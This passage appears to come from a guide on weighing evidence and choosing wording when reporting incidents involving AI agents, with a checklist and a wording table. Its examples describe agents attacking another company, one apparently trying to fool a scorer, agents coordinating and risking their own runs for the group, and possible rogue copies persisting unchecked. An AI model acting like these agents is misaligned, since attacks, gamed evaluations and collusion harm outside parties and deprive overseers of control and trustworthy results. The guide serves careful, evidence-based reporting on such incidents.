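4. **Records.** Who selected the logs, by what rule, and could the agents have altered them?
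5. **Control of the text.** Who could redact or edit it? Decide whether the missing details matter for your question, even if they didn't matter for the authors'.
6. **Interests.** Who paid, who needs whose cooperation, and who sells something related? Ask this about critics and journalists too.
7. **Counts.** What exactly counted as a case, and out of how many?
8. **Reading.** Did a person check the passages, or only a model? Look for an error rate.
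9. **Quotations.** Are they verbatim, do they come from one agent, and how common was the behaviour?
10. **Motive.** Did the agent write its reason before it acted, and does its later conduct fit?
11. **Cause.** Has anyone rerun the task with the suspected cause removed?
12. **Independence.** Do the sources have separate records, or are they repeating each other?

A short news story will rarely cover all twelve questions. If it leaves out the scope, the denominator and the source of the records, it is safer to rely on it only for the claim that something happened.

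### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records from two parties agree | State it as fact | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Outsiders checked one party's records | "METR found, using OpenAI's data" | METR found, using OpenAI's data, that about 1,200 agents used the board |
| A model classified the logs and people checked some of the results | "An estimated", with the definition | An estimated 700 agents took some part in the attack |
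| Reasons written before the act match later conduct | "Appears to have wanted" | PHASEONE appears to have wanted a way to fool the scorer |
| Selected passages without a count | "Some" or "at least one" | Some agents asked whether the attack was ethical |
| A search found nothing | "Found no case in", with the set searched | METR found no agent in about 1,300 transcripts that tried to alert a human |
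| One party's statement that nobody else has confirmed | "According to" | According to Trajectory Labs, its agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon |
| A forecast or overall judgement | "Thinks" or "expects", with a name | Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to a takeover |

The phrase "consistent with" needs care because it can describe strong evidence or almost none. METR says its estimate of activity lost in resets is consistent with its message trace, and there it is comparing two measurements that could have disagreed. Patel says lasting rogue copies inside OpenAI are consistent with public evidence, but hardly any public evidence exists that could have ruled them out, so "nobody outside OpenAI has checked" would be clearer.

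More careful wording doesn't have to be dull or much longer. Lieu could have written that several agents directed the others, some risked ending their own runs to help the group, and about 700 took part in an attack on another company.
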